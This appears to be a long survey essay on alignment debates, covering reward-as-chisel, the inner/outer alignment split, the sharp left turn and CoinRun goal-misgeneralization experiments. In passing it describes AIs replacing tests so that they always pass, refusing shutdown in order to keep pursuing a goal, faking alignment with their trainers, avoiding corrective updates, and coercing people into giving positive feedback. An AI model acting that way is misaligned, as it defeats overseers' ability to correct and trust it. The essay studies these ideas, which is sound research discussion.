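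Even then, the argument applies only to a robot that cares about the physical number. Turner complained that people use "loss function" for four different things: the physical process that computes a number, the mathematical function behind it, a function that somehow encodes a goal, and an agent's desire for a low loss. A robot that cared about the mathematical function would gain nothing by editing the computer's memory, since the function would still assign the same values. But it would still have a reason to look for plans that the function overrates, like the plan that fooled the simulated person.

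### The dog and the chisel

Even if somebody found a robust grader, Turner saw no need to use it as the loss function. He had argued in July that reward is a chisel that changes the network, and on that view any reward that makes the right changes would be enough.

His everyday example of reward shaping is a dog that learns to stand on its hind legs. The trainer first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws, although that isn't the goal. Suppose the dog lifts its paws in one try out of five but stands up by chance only once in 10,000 tries. A trainer who rewards only standing will wait an average of 10,000 tries to give the first treat, compared with five for a trainer who starts with the paws. Once the dog lifts its paws regularly, the trainer can start to require more for a treat.

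The first reward works well as a step in training, even though it misdescribes what the trainer wants. A dog that maximized it would lift its paws all day and never stand. Udell made the same point about raising children. Parents can safely encourage things in a five-year-old that they would not want an adult to pursue with all their intelligence. Most would find it strange to try to design a childhood in which even a brilliant child would find no harmful way to excel.

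Turner also restated, in programming terms, his July claim that a reward doesn't express a goal. A type specifies what kind of thing a piece of data is, and a program that expects a list of names cannot use a temperature instead. He argued that a loss function similarly has the wrong type to be a goal, because it returns a number for computing an update. Someone has to interpret the function before it describes how the world should be.

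Pope illustrated the gap with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained only to predict text. He wrote that it is easy to get GPT-3 to select difficult examples for its own future training, which leads to more prediction errors. A system that wanted to predict well should avoid this. The example supports the distinction less clearly than it seems to, because practice on hard examples might reduce errors later.

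The type argument shows that a loss function doesn't have to express a goal, but some naturally do. A reward for winning at chess, for example, ranks outcomes as a player would. Turner would reply that the ranking still affects the update only through the numbers it produces.

Training is commonly described as making networks score well. Shah compared this description to Newtonian mechanics, which is easier to use but fails in some situations, and the description in terms of individual updates to quantum mechanics. Turner complained that when he described the updates, many researchers treated his description as an opinion peculiar to shard theory rather than a more accurate account of the training they already knew.

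Thinking about updates led Turner to ask when accurate rewards matter most. A superintelligent AI could secretly set its step size to zero if it didn't want to change, or choose its own rewards if it did. The score engineers gave to its plan for a high-tech factory would hardly matter at that stage. Turner therefore advised engineers to concentrate on the early and middle parts of training, as in his diamond plan. This would be a considerable change in priorities for people trying to solve outer alignment, who worry most about plans too complex for humans to judge.

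The advice depends on the AI acquiring good values in time. In a footnote on Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, Turner writes that a loss function can also hit back at bad behavior, but only while the AI's values can still change. A smart AI that had already settled on power and winning games could probably avoid the updates that would correct it. Yudkowsky had a similar fear, but Turner saw an earlier period when training could succeed.

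He also suspected that trying to make an AI behave correctly in every situation could do harm. Suppose an AI already cares about people, and engineers want to stop it from ever leaving the lab without permission. They use adversarial training, which means searching for situations where the AI misbehaves and penalizing it there. The search produces a case where the AI believes that someone outside is dying and that asking for permission would take too long. The AI leaves to help and receives a penalty. The penalty may make it less likely to leave without permission, but may also make it less inclined to help a dying person.

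Turner called this concern mostly theoretical and wasn't arguing against all adversarial training, but the example does show a drawback of Ziegler's guarantee that an AI's decisions must be acceptable in every possible deployment. Turner doubted that any human had ever met such a standard, and guessed that even Gandhi would go on a killing spree in some situation. He would rather have an AI that wants to stay kind and avoids situations that would change it.

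### What people do with their rewards

Turner returns to the example of people to argue against the goal of building an AI that cares only about its objective. He compares a person's values with the reward circuits in that person's brain, not with evolution, which he considers a loose analogy for AI training. How the circuits came to exist does not matter for this comparison, and he suggests imagining that the brain appeared out of nowhere.

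A soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. If he were trying to activate his reward circuits as reliably as possible, this would be a terrible choice. Turner attributes the decision to the soldier's concern for his friends and country, which earlier rewards had built up. The soldier's loyalty is an inner alignment failure relative to his reward circuits. Turner believes the same of altruism and love for one's family.

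Pope concluded that values compatible with human life have only ever arisen through inner alignment failures. He argued that researchers should therefore find out which values such failures produce under which conditions, and then arrange for an AI to have a failure that leads to good values. He thought almost nobody had looked for solutions of this kind because the field had defined inner alignment failures as something to avoid.

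The phrase "human-compatible" is a problem because whatever values people had acquired, by whatever process, would now be the human values. The process did not have to hit a target someone had chosen beforehand, as engineers must with an AI. So the soldier example shows that reinforcement can produce concern for other people, which is important, but not that an inner alignment failure is a good way to produce a value of one's choice.

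Turner raises another complication himself. In late 2020 he and his girlfriend played *Untitled Goose Game*, in which the player controls a badly behaved goose. His affection for her spread to geese, and he now finds it rewarding just to think about them. If learning makes valued things rewarding in this way, what people value will usually overlap with what they find rewarding. The soldier may have found the thought of saving his friends rewarding. His choice still wasn't a good way to get future rewards, but it is harder to be sure that reward played no part in it.

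Turner's evidence on outer alignment in people includes a medical case from 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's brain to relieve severe chronic pain. She could control the current herself and discovered that a strong current felt erotic. Over the next two years, she often spent whole days stimulating herself and lost interest in her husband and children. By the time her family pressured her to get help, she had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the device.

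Turner takes this as an example of what happens when someone optimizes the human reward circuits fairly well, and is glad that people don't normally do so. The case is strong evidence that these circuits are unsafe to maximize, but it also weakens the idea that learned values protect people from pursuing reward. In July, Turner had advised keeping a reward button away from an AI until the AI could model what pressing it would do. The patient was an adult with a family and established values, but she kept pressing her button. It is unclear whether the current acted on the brain's learning signal or only produced pleasure, so the comparison with an AI's reward is uncertain for both points.

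### How much is the human case worth?

Turner used a small argument from probability theory to answer the objection that engineers don't have to copy nature, since airplanes fly without flapping their wings. If inner alignment were a good and feasible way to give a mind human-compatible values, it would be somewhat more likely that people get their values that way. If they in fact get them through inner alignment failures, this counts against the method, even though brains and AIs differ in many ways.

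Turner guessed that the evidence was worth about one bit, which means that it doubles the odds:

new odds = old odds × 2

Someone who gives a 50 percent chance to Turner's hypothesis, that inner alignment failures are the right way to get such values into an AI, starts with odds of 1 to 1. Doubling those odds gives 2 to 1, or 67 percent. A skeptic who starts at 20 percent, or 1 to 4, moves to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Someone who starts at 90 percent moves to about 95 percent.

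This is a modest shift, although Turner says the evidence from people arrives "billions and billions of times over". The two can both be reasonable, because billions of people provide a lot of evidence about how human brains form values, but their brains all have similar reward circuits and learn in similar ways. As evidence about which methods will work on an AI, they are closer to one case than to billions. A reader who doubts that people are inner alignment failures, or that the comparison with AI holds, should shift by less than one bit.

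### What Turner concedes

Much of the essay is a dialogue between Turner and an imaginary defender of outer alignment, to whom he concedes several points. The defender says that in chess, rewarding a program for winning is enough. Turner agrees, because a program can check exactly whether a game has been won, and a human who rewarded particular moves, such as taking the queen, would only hinder the program. He doubts that the same method is best for an AGI in the real world, where nobody has such a clear test of success.

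The defender also points out that rewarding AIs for good behavior and penalizing them for bad behavior has worked well in practice. Turner accepts this as sensible advice, other things being equal. For example, rewarding an AI whenever it makes him smile will probably strengthen some tendencies that are good for people. But he rejects the much stronger claim that designers must find a reward that expresses human values and that no AI could exploit, even in situations far outside human experience. He accuses his opponents of a "motte and bailey", retreating to a modest claim under criticism and then returning to the ambitious one. He also thinks the habit of rewarding good outcomes comes partly from history, since engineers in the 1950s were already designing control systems to optimize a measure of performance.

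The defender also argues that engineers control reward functions far better than they control learned values, and that there is a large body of mathematics about reward functions. Turner grants the first point. He is willing to set aside the mathematics, including a theorem he had proved himself, because being able to calculate something doesn't make it the right thing to calculate.

The defender then suggests that inner alignment would at least save engineers from having to understand training in detail. Turner doesn't see why it would, since a network that pursues exactly one objective would also need a precise internal structure, which training would have to create. In the usual picture, an agent makes decisions through a smaller agent inside it that consults a grader. Charles Foster, who commented on a draft, thought someone would still have to explain how the smaller agent decides.

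Turner's largest concession was that Hubinger's looser definition, the one with the gold coins, is compatible with some shard theory stories. He noted one remaining disadvantage, which is that designers who choose the reward because it appears to describe the goal can no longer adjust it just to get better updates. They would have to influence the result in other ways, such as through the network's design or the training settings.

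Given these concessions, the essay's criticism is strong against anyone who hopes to build an AI that maximizes a perfect score, but much weaker against researchers who use "outer" and "inner" to sort the ways training can fail.

### The situations that do arise

In the comments, Steiner defended a limited form of robust grading by separating two kinds of unusual situation. A grader doesn't have to handle situations that have no natural reason to occur, such as a sequence of lights and clicks that would brainwash a person into kicking puppies. Other situations are missing from the training data but follow naturally from the way the world works. For example, an image generator's training data may not include a chair shaped like an avocado, but someone will ask for one.

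An AI that trains in the real world will constantly meet situations of the second kind, and a capable AI can predict many of them. Steiner thought the reward had to remain correct in those situations. If the diamond robot hides a diamond from the sensors and gets no reward for being near it, it learns about the sensors rather than about diamonds from that update.

Turner asked why this would matter so much. Steiner answered that there might be many concepts close to the intended one. If "diamond" had no near neighbors, slightly inaccurate rewards would still lead to it. But if there are many similar concepts, small errors can move the robot's values from one to the next. As examples of such errors, he mentioned software that freezes for a few minutes and pieces of cubic zirconia, a common imitation of diamond, included by accident. The change could resemble the way people gradually revise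 a political belief as the culture around them changes, without noticing any conflict. It need not feel like an addiction to the agent.

Turner replied that even if this is true, engineers only have to reward the robot carefully in situations it actually encounters, until it is smart enough to guide its own training. He is right that this is far less demanding than grading every possible plan correctly. But Steiner's version still requires accurate rewards in new situations, including some that the robot brings about itself. How accurate they have to be depends on whether learned values stay stable or drift, and neither of them could say which. Steiner didn't expect to find a concept as complicated as human values ready-made in a network, and he thought the AI would have to want human feedback and be able to reflect on itself.

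### Does this make alignment easier?

One reviewer of the essay accepted nearly all of its premises but drew the opposite conclusion. The reviewer argued that if robust grading is extremely hard, and a loss function shapes a network without determining its goal, then engineers have even less control than they thought. The reviewer expected a bizarre policy whose values nobody could infer from its training.

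Turner's discussion of smiles shows how he would respond. Suppose engineers reward an AI whenever it makes a person smile. This is hopeless as an objective to maximize, because an AI could force people to smile. But Turner thinks it fails as a training method only if none of the likely sequences of updates would lead the AI to care about people. He says that nobody knows what the method would produce, so he doesn't claim it is safe, and he thinks researchers should find out before they argue about much more complicated schemes.

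The reviewer and Turner agree that nobody knows this, but the reviewer treats the uncertainty as a reason for pessimism, while Turner treats it as an open question. His argument removes one reason for despair, which is that people cannot write down a goal that is safe to maximize. But it doesn't provide a way to control what an AI learns, which Turner calls the bottleneck. He doubted that anyone would develop a precise theory of training before it was needed, though he expected rough insights to help. He said he would become more pessimistic if, after about a year, he had no experimentally confirmed insights that depended on seeing loss as a chisel.

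A later commenter was surprised to learn that researchers treated outer and inner alignment as two problems to solve separately. The commenter had always used the distinction as a checklist for finding flaws in a proposal. The human equivalent of solving them separately would be to write a strict code of ethics and then follow it to the letter, and the commenter couldn't think of anyone admired for their morals who lived that way.

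### Byrnes and Hubinger keep the terms

Byrnes said he endorsed the title of Turner's essay, though he couldn't remember whether he agreed with everything in it. He still continued to use both terms. In *Reward Function Design*, from December 2025, he applies them to agents that judge plans using a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. Outer misalignment occurs when the reward function rewards behavior the programmer didn't want or penalizes behavior the programmer did want. For example, an AI rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests might get the reward by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. Inner misalignment occurs when the value function comes to rate new plans differently than the reward function would.

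Used this way, the terms describe two kinds of mistake, and using them doesn't require building an AI that pursues its reward. Byrnes thought that if a reward function already responds exactly to the behavior the programmer wants, replacing it with one that makes mistakes would only make things worse. Byrnes was discussing the motives of a finished AGI, and a reward that is useful at the beginning can still be a mistake if it never changes. The dog example is therefore consistent with this claim. Treats for lifted paws reward something the trainer doesn't want, but the trainer stops giving them once the dog can stand.

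Byrnes's examples show why he doesn't want perfect inner alignment either. When people avoid an addictive drug, as in Udell's heroin example, their learned value function overrides their reward function. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own rewards to suit their values. The person would consider this a success, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent escaping from it.

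Byrnes describes the underlying problem as a choice between training an agent's desires too much and too little. With too much training, the desires fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's errors. If the reward includes human feedback, for example, the agent might kidnap people's families to force them to give positive feedback. With too little, the desires depend on the order of the agent's early experiences and may extend to new situations in unexpected ways. Byrnes thinks stopping this training after a set time is too crude, but he has no good solution. Turner's advice to be careful early in training therefore looks incomplete, because it doesn't cover when to stop training the desires.

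Byrnes also drew a different lesson, that researchers should work on designing reward functions. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he writes that talk of inner and outer misalignment has helped clarify the problem but has not led to a good solution. He thinks researchers have considered too narrow a range of reward functions. Most of them depend only on what an agent does, so a penalty for lying can look the same as a penalty for getting caught. He wants researchers to study rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking, as he believes some human social instincts do. This is compatible with seeing reward as a chisel, but it puts more emphasis on how the reward is designed.

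Hubinger had admitted that the original terms assumed too much about how people would build an aligned AI. He still organized his case for concern around them in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025 and adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The essay describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well in situations nobody can check.

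Neither definition mentions an AI that pursues its loss function, so Turner's objection to building one doesn't apply, but his argument about timing still does. Hubinger's outer problem begins when engineers can no longer reliably tell whether an output is good. Turner expected the AI's values to be settled before that stage. Hubinger worried that later training, especially on long tasks like running a business, could create a new agent with its own goals instead of drawing on a character the model had already learned. In early 2024 he had put the chance of a catastrophe from this kind of training at 20 to 25 percent.

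Hubinger considered most language models of 2025 fairly well aligned. He thought developers had not really encountered the outer problem yet, since people could still check what the models were doing. They had encountered the inner problem, since some models had pretended to share their trainers' aims. But he thought this was an easy form of the problem, because the models often wrote down their bad reasons where people could read them.

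## 2022 to 2025: whether good values survive a leap in ability

Turner's advice to concentrate on early training assumes that good values will last as the AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares expected otherwise. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that once an AI's abilities start to extend far beyond its training, its alignment won't extend with them. Soares called the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*, published in June 2022.

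### Why abilities would outrun values

Soares expected that some team's AI would eventually generalize well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so threaten the world more or less by itself. It might not need any training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the moon without generations of selection for good rocket engineers. He wasn't assuming that the AI would rewrite its own code. People can't redesign their brains, but they use machines to fly faster and carry more than any other animal.

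Soares compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into once they come close. Systems can learn to think accurately from many different tasks, just as people can learn the same arithmetic from sharing out apples or counting coins. But good thinking can serve any goal, so learning it doesn't determine a system's goals. Soares sees no comparable well that would pull those goals towards the ones its designers have.

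Yudkowsky's argument that reality corrects beliefs but not goals leads to the same conclusion. If the diamond robot wrongly believes a corridor is open, it runs into a wall whether it is looking for diamonds or glass. But a robot that prefers glass can keep preferring it without ever making a wrong prediction. In a comment that Turner quotes, Yudkowsky added that the loss function does provide correction, but it doesn't capture what people really want.

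Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that has trained its AIs in many video games and simulations. The AIs pursue an objective that the engineers described in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, they don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions well. The engineers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one of the AIs takes the sharp left turn. It still avoids talking itself into believing that bad situations are unlikely, because clear judgment helps with any goal, but it stops letting people shut it down, because it can't pursue its goal once it is off.

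Yudkowsky compares this to training a system to do arithmetic correctly, except that it answers 555 to 222 + 222. The exception might hold for problems like those in training, but a system that has learned the general rules of addition will probably drop it on very different problems.

### Bananas and fruit

In January 2023, Turner answered that alignment has no separate tendency to fail as an AI improves. In his example, engineers want a future with lots of bananas and think their AI cares about bananas, but it mainly cares about fruit in general and only pretends to prefer bananas. Once it is powerful enough, it kills everyone and makes a huge amount of fruit, only some of it bananas. Turner grants that something generalized badly, but he argues that the AI's values didn't break down when it became more capable. It never had the value the engineers wanted, so they should have trained it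 differently.

Turner had already accepted most of Yudkowsky's item 21, including the difference it depends on between how capabilities and values are corrected. He noted in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that training can correct values only while they can still change, and he wrote that reality always corrects poor capabilities. A successful AGI therefore keeps becoming more capable long after its values have settled. If they settle on fruit or power, people will face an increasingly capable AI with the wrong values.

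He did not accept that growing ability damages values that were right to begin with. He argued that an AI that really cared about bananas would steer its later training so that it kept making them, as the robot in his diamond story protects its interest in diamonds. He considered this argument reasonably strong but not conclusive. He still thought the main difficulty was that training might instil the wrong values in the first place.

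The banana example applies to only one of the two claims in Soares's essay. His first claim is that the leap reveals an AI's alignment to have been shallow. That fairly describes the AI that wanted fruit, and on this point he and Turner differ mainly in wording. His second claim, which the example doesn't address, is that becoming more capable is liable to break alignment properties the AI already had, because an AI with almost any goal has reason to stay in operation.

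This second danger is serious for a habit like accepting shutdown, even if Turner is right. An AI that wants bananas has a reason to protect that desire, but also a reason to drop any habit that lets people switch it off. Turner's argument therefore offers some hope that an AI will keep its goals, but little hope that it will keep accepting correction unless it also values being correctable.

One critic on LessWrong disputed Yudkowsky's item 22, which denies that alignment has a simple core. The critic thought there might be a simple and fairly standard way to reflect correctly on one's values, much as scientific discovery relies on a few general rules of inference. If so, becoming smarter would help an AI work out what its values imply. That would make a good outcome more likely if the AI started with roughly the right values. It would help less if the AI started out valuing fruit, unless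 good reflection also led AIs with different starting values to the same final values.

### Evolution and the wrong comparison

Yudkowsky's main evidence is that evolution selected people's ancestors for passing on their genes, and people ended up wanting other things. In item 15, he adds that people's behaviour diverged from genetic fitness late. By his rough figures, people took up farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in ability, and even then the divergence was not immediate. Contraception and other new technology arrived in a fast burst near the end. Someone checking people's alignment with evolution's objective before that burst might have found little wrong.

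Yudkowsky expected readers to object that gradient descent transmits more information than natural selection does. He replied that evolution is the only optimization process known to have produced a general intelligence. He advised readers to distrust anyone who ignored this one warning, especially if they didn't offer equally dire warnings in its place.

Pope had been arguing since August 2022 that evolution was the wrong comparison. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023), a long reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, repeated the argument in March 2023. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, while Yudkowsky had argued on the podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity.

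According to Pope, evolution can influence only people's reward circuits and the way they learn, and their values form afterwards through experience. Gradient descent instead adjusts the network that contains an AI's values.

Evolution also had no way to make people value genetic fitness itself, because early humans had no concept of it. It selected circuits that rewarded things like sugar and fat, which at the time correlated with having more descendants. Pope thought it would have been an enormous coincidence if those circuits had also led people to value fitness once they learned about it. He compared this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. An AI, however, will presumably learn what human values are during training.

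This is a strong reason not to predict the results of AI training from evolution's failure. But gradient descent is less direct than Pope's contrast suggests. It computes its updates from the network's outputs, so it cannot directly favour a desire for bananas over a desire for fruit if both produce the same outputs.

Pope prefers the comparison between people's reward circuits and their values, but he and Turner describe human values as inner alignment failures relative to those circuits. The human case therefore supports optimism only if engineers can predict which values a given course of rewards will produce.

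### Ice cream and strawberries

Yudkowsky had used ice cream to illustrate how a new environment can expose a mismatch. Evolution shaped people to want honey and cooked gazelle, but ice cream suits their taste buds better than either. In Pope's explanation of the same facts, ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt had more children, so people inherited circuits that reward these foods. Someone who tries ice cream gets a reward and becomes more inclined to seek it out. Companies profit by selling foods that produce strong preferences.

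The preference for ice cream forms only because eating it triggers a reward. Pope concludes that engineers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, especially since engineers often use learned reward functions whose details nobody knows. His explanation accounts for the ice cream case without any mysterious failure of learning. But his remedy works only when somebody recognizes the bad action, and it is harder to apply when an AI keeps learning in situations its engineers did not foresee.

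Pope also rejected one of MIRI's standard tests, which asks for an AI that copies a strawberry down to its cells and then does nothing else. Soares explained that copying the strawberry requires great ability, and that getting the AI to do this particular task would show that people can direct it. Stopping afterwards would show that it accepts correction or shares a delicate human notion of inaction. Pope replied that nobody could raise a child to care only about duplicating a strawberry, either. He argued that how well a behaviour can be trained depends largely on how many examples of it exist. People have written a great deal about being helpful and honest, but there are hardly any examples of duplicating strawberries. On this view, alignment doesn't need a simple core if the training data contain enough of the right behaviour. However, an AI's behaviour in familiar cases doesn't settle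 what it will do in unfamiliar ones.

### Culture and humanity's leap

A month later, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attributed the sudden growth in human abilities to cultural transmission. In other species, he wrote, everything an animal learns in its lifetime disappears when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. People pass some of what they learn to the next generation, so knowledge can accumulate much faster than genes change.

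Pope gives a rough estimate of the difference. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, that a generation lasts 20 years, and that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture:

2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

1.2 billion × 1/10,000 = 120,000

Evolution makes one update in the same period, so by this estimate culture is about 100,000 times faster. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the guess of one part in 10,000, because the fraction would have to be about one in a billion for culture to be as slow as evolution. It depends more on the assumption that an update to a brain carries about as much information as a generation of natural selection, though Pope thinks it probably carries more.

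In this account, individual brains improved smoothly as they grew larger. Human history changed sharply when culture began to preserve what brains learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost at death. Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning in this way, because they put most of their computing power into training a single large model rather than millions of short-lived learners whose knowledge they throw away.

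Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but each one uses far more computing power than the last. For example, if every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Reusing the earlier training perfectly would help a little, but it wouldn't produce a leap like the one culture made possible.

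Pope writes that to repeat humanity's leap by the same mechanism, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learning process whose own training objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps. If that company's cars explode, other car makers don't have to worry that cars in general tend to explode.

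Pope argues that developers have no reason to give an inner learning process a billion times as much computing power as the outer one. As evidence, he cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, in which an outer process trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. The inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

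Pope also argues that people today learn from today's rewards and experiences, rather than being trained by evolution in an earlier world and tested in this one. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two networks trained separately on different data. On this view, the difference in their behaviour is weak evidence of how one trained network will behave when its surroundings change.

### Replies about culture

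After Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered it in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thought the three conditions were stricter than necessary. In his view, it makes no difference whether anyone creates the inner process deliberately, and the process needs only an advantage at the tasks that matter, not billions of times more power. He added that supervision could be present but ineffective. Natural selection, for instance, still acts on human culture but has not kept people devoted to having descendants.

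He also argued that evolution must be some evidence about the danger of AI. If people had developed civilization gradually over millions of years and consciously tried to pass on as many genes as possible, he reasoned, everyone would worry less about AI, so the actual history should make them worry more. Turner had used the same principle to argue that the way people form their values counts against inner alignment.

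Pope argues that once people know what caused humanity's leap, and know that the cause is missing from AI training, the leap adds no further evidence. Similarly, a car exploding is much less alarming to someone who knows that a landmine caused it. The principle is right, but it doesn't settle the dispute. To use the leap as evidence, Mowshowitz needs to show either that Pope has the wrong cause or that something like it could occur in AI.

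*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, another response to the prize, criticizes Pope's account of what caused humanity's leap in ability. It calls his description of evolutionary history misleading, especially the claim that other animals' learning dies with them. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to use tools by watching their elders. If many species have some culture, having culture is not enough to explain humanity's leap. Something must have made human culture accumulate much faster, and a change in individual intelligence is one candidate.

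A reader of Pope's essay raised a related problem. Human abilities seem to have jumped twice, first when people began to behave in recognizably modern ways and again when they took up farming and built complex societies. Pope's explanation covers the first jump but not the second, because people already had culture by then. The reader suspected that general features of human intelligence better explained the second jump, in which case AI might make a similar one.

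### Could AI research have the same effect?

Mowshowitz based his other argument on Pope's own predictions. Pope accepted that AI could improve very quickly, either because AIs help with AI research or because they seek out new training data. Mowshowitz answered that both resemble what culture did for people, who learned to teach each other and to create lessons for their children. If many copies of an AI could do research at the level of a human expert, and much faster, he saw no reason progress shouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude. Even if the speedup took a few years, it would be sharp by the standards of human history.

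Pope thought that neither route would suddenly release anywhere near as much unused learning as culture had. He also expected alignment techniques to survive such progress. He listed eight, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers provide the reward. He compared them with eleven recent advances in capability and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. For example, a new network design might disrupt a feedback method's settings, but engineers could adjust them.

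His main exception was interpretability, because methods for reading one kind of network may not work on another. He also thought that letting AIs refine their own training data was riskier, since repeated rounds could move them away from human values. To measure these conflicts, he suggested that researchers pick a technique and an advance at random and test whether one weakens the other.

Mowshowitz granted that the existing results were some evidence, because they could have turned out worse. But he pointed out that all the techniques had worked on systems of similar ability, whereas the prediction was that they would fail on much more capable ones. He also found little comfort in Pope's idea that ancient and modern people are separate training runs. If values depend heavily on the details of training, and developers keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods, the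 systems' values could change each time.

In a comment on Pope's essay, Byrnes wrote that people and AlphaZero can learn on their own, while the language models of the time could not. He expected future models to gain this ability. Pope's 88 pairs provide little evidence about models that learn on their own, because they concern models that engineers train and then release.

The 2025 review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also treats this difference as important. It presents the case that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and the case for the reverse. It traces part of the disagreement to assumptions about whether an AI works autonomously or under supervision. People can check and correct a supervised AI's behaviour as it learns, whereas an autonomous AI may develop new ideas that nobody has checked. The review's author is mostly pessimistic but suggests some approaches that might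 work.

One commenter on the review expected abilities to grow fairly smoothly, so that developers could learn from each generation of models and add whatever was missing to the next one's training data. The commenter granted that this argument could fail if AIs improved themselves without human involvement, and wanted that banned. Someone replied that the lack of a sharp left turn so far was no reason to think there would never be one. This is true, but smooth progress does give developers more chances to notice problems, which are especially valuable if Yudkowsky is right that alignment must work on the first critical attempt.

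### Yudkowsky's answers and the 2025 book

Yudkowsky responded to Pope directly but briefly in the comments. He called *My Objections* "kinda long" and asked Pope for his strongest point. Pope named a passage on whether current AI improves itself, but said he would most like an answer to the sections on evolution. Yudkowsky addressed only self-improvement, explaining that he had meant GPT-4 doesn't become smarter each time someone runs it. Pope accepted that he had misunderstood this, but still disagreed with the clarified argument.

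Yudkowsky also found it strange that Pope had answered an unrehearsed podcast for a general audience, and suggested that he answer an item from *AGI Ruin* instead. Another commenter, Vaniver, thought Pope could fairly ask what Yudkowsky thought the post was, since Pope had been writing on the forum for over two years and had commented on the list. Pope pointed out that his August 2022 essay had quoted item 16 of the list and disputed its use of evolution. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that Yudkowsky had already debated his views at length with Christiano, Ngo and Shah, and did not owe every critic a reply.

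Neither Yudkowsky in this exchange nor Mowshowitz in his response directly answered two of Pope's points on evolution. The first is that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness before they had a concept of it. In item 22, Yudkowsky assumes that wanting fitness would have been a fairly easy solution for evolution to find, but he doesn't explain how evolution could have found it before people had the concept. The second is the experimental evidence that devoting a lot of resources to an inner learning process brings little benefit. Mowshowitz questions why the process would need billions of times more power, but he doesn't discuss those experiments.

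In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book claims that companies like OpenAI are trying to build AI smarter than people at everything, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) considered the book the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom, but complained that it offers vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of the evidence readers would expect.

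Pope had made a similar complaint about evolutionary analogies for AI, which he had come to distrust because their worrying implications tended to disappear once he looked at how evolution worked. An analogy can still show that a failure is possible, as Hubinger and colleagues said in 2019 of their own use of evolution. To show that the failure is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares need to argue that the same causes operate in AI. Their argument from correction does not depend on evolution, and Turner accepted much of it, but it does not establish how often training instils the wrong values.

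Soares had anticipated the charge of unfalsifiability in 2022. He denied that he would ignore evidence, but said that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expected models to improve on such tests before the sharp left turn. He conceded that this was inconvenient, since people who doubted him would probably keep doubting until it was too late. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AIs that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He could not say beforehand what those levels were and only hoped to recognize them.

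## 2022 to 2026: experiments on what training puts into a network

In December 2022, Turner set a test for the chisel view. Within about a year, it had to lead to insights that experiments confirmed and that nobody would have had without it. A reader later asked him how the test had turned out. It is easier to judge whether experiments confirmed an insight than whether someone would have had it without the chisel view.

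### The coin at the end of the level

In an experiment older than the test, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Collecting the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, which varied too much for the network to succeed by memorizing moves.

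The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal in training. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined such a failure in their 2019 red-door example, and this experiment produced one in a trained network.

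The share of coins an agent collects can be misleading, because agents sometimes run into one by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained in this way did not seek out the coin but still got it in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the trained agent may have done slightly better just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

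Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned to pursue instead. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. On 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

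So the same reward had taught the critic to value the wall and the actor to move right. This fits Udell's prediction that training instils several stand-ins for reward. But it doesn't show two shards competing over a decision, because the critic doesn't choose moves.

In another game, the agent got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the edge of the screen. Soares had feared something like this in the diamond plan, where rewards for diamonds might also make the robot value whatever helped it get them. Shard theory predicts it too, since rewards strengthen the steps that lead to them.

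### Goal or habit?

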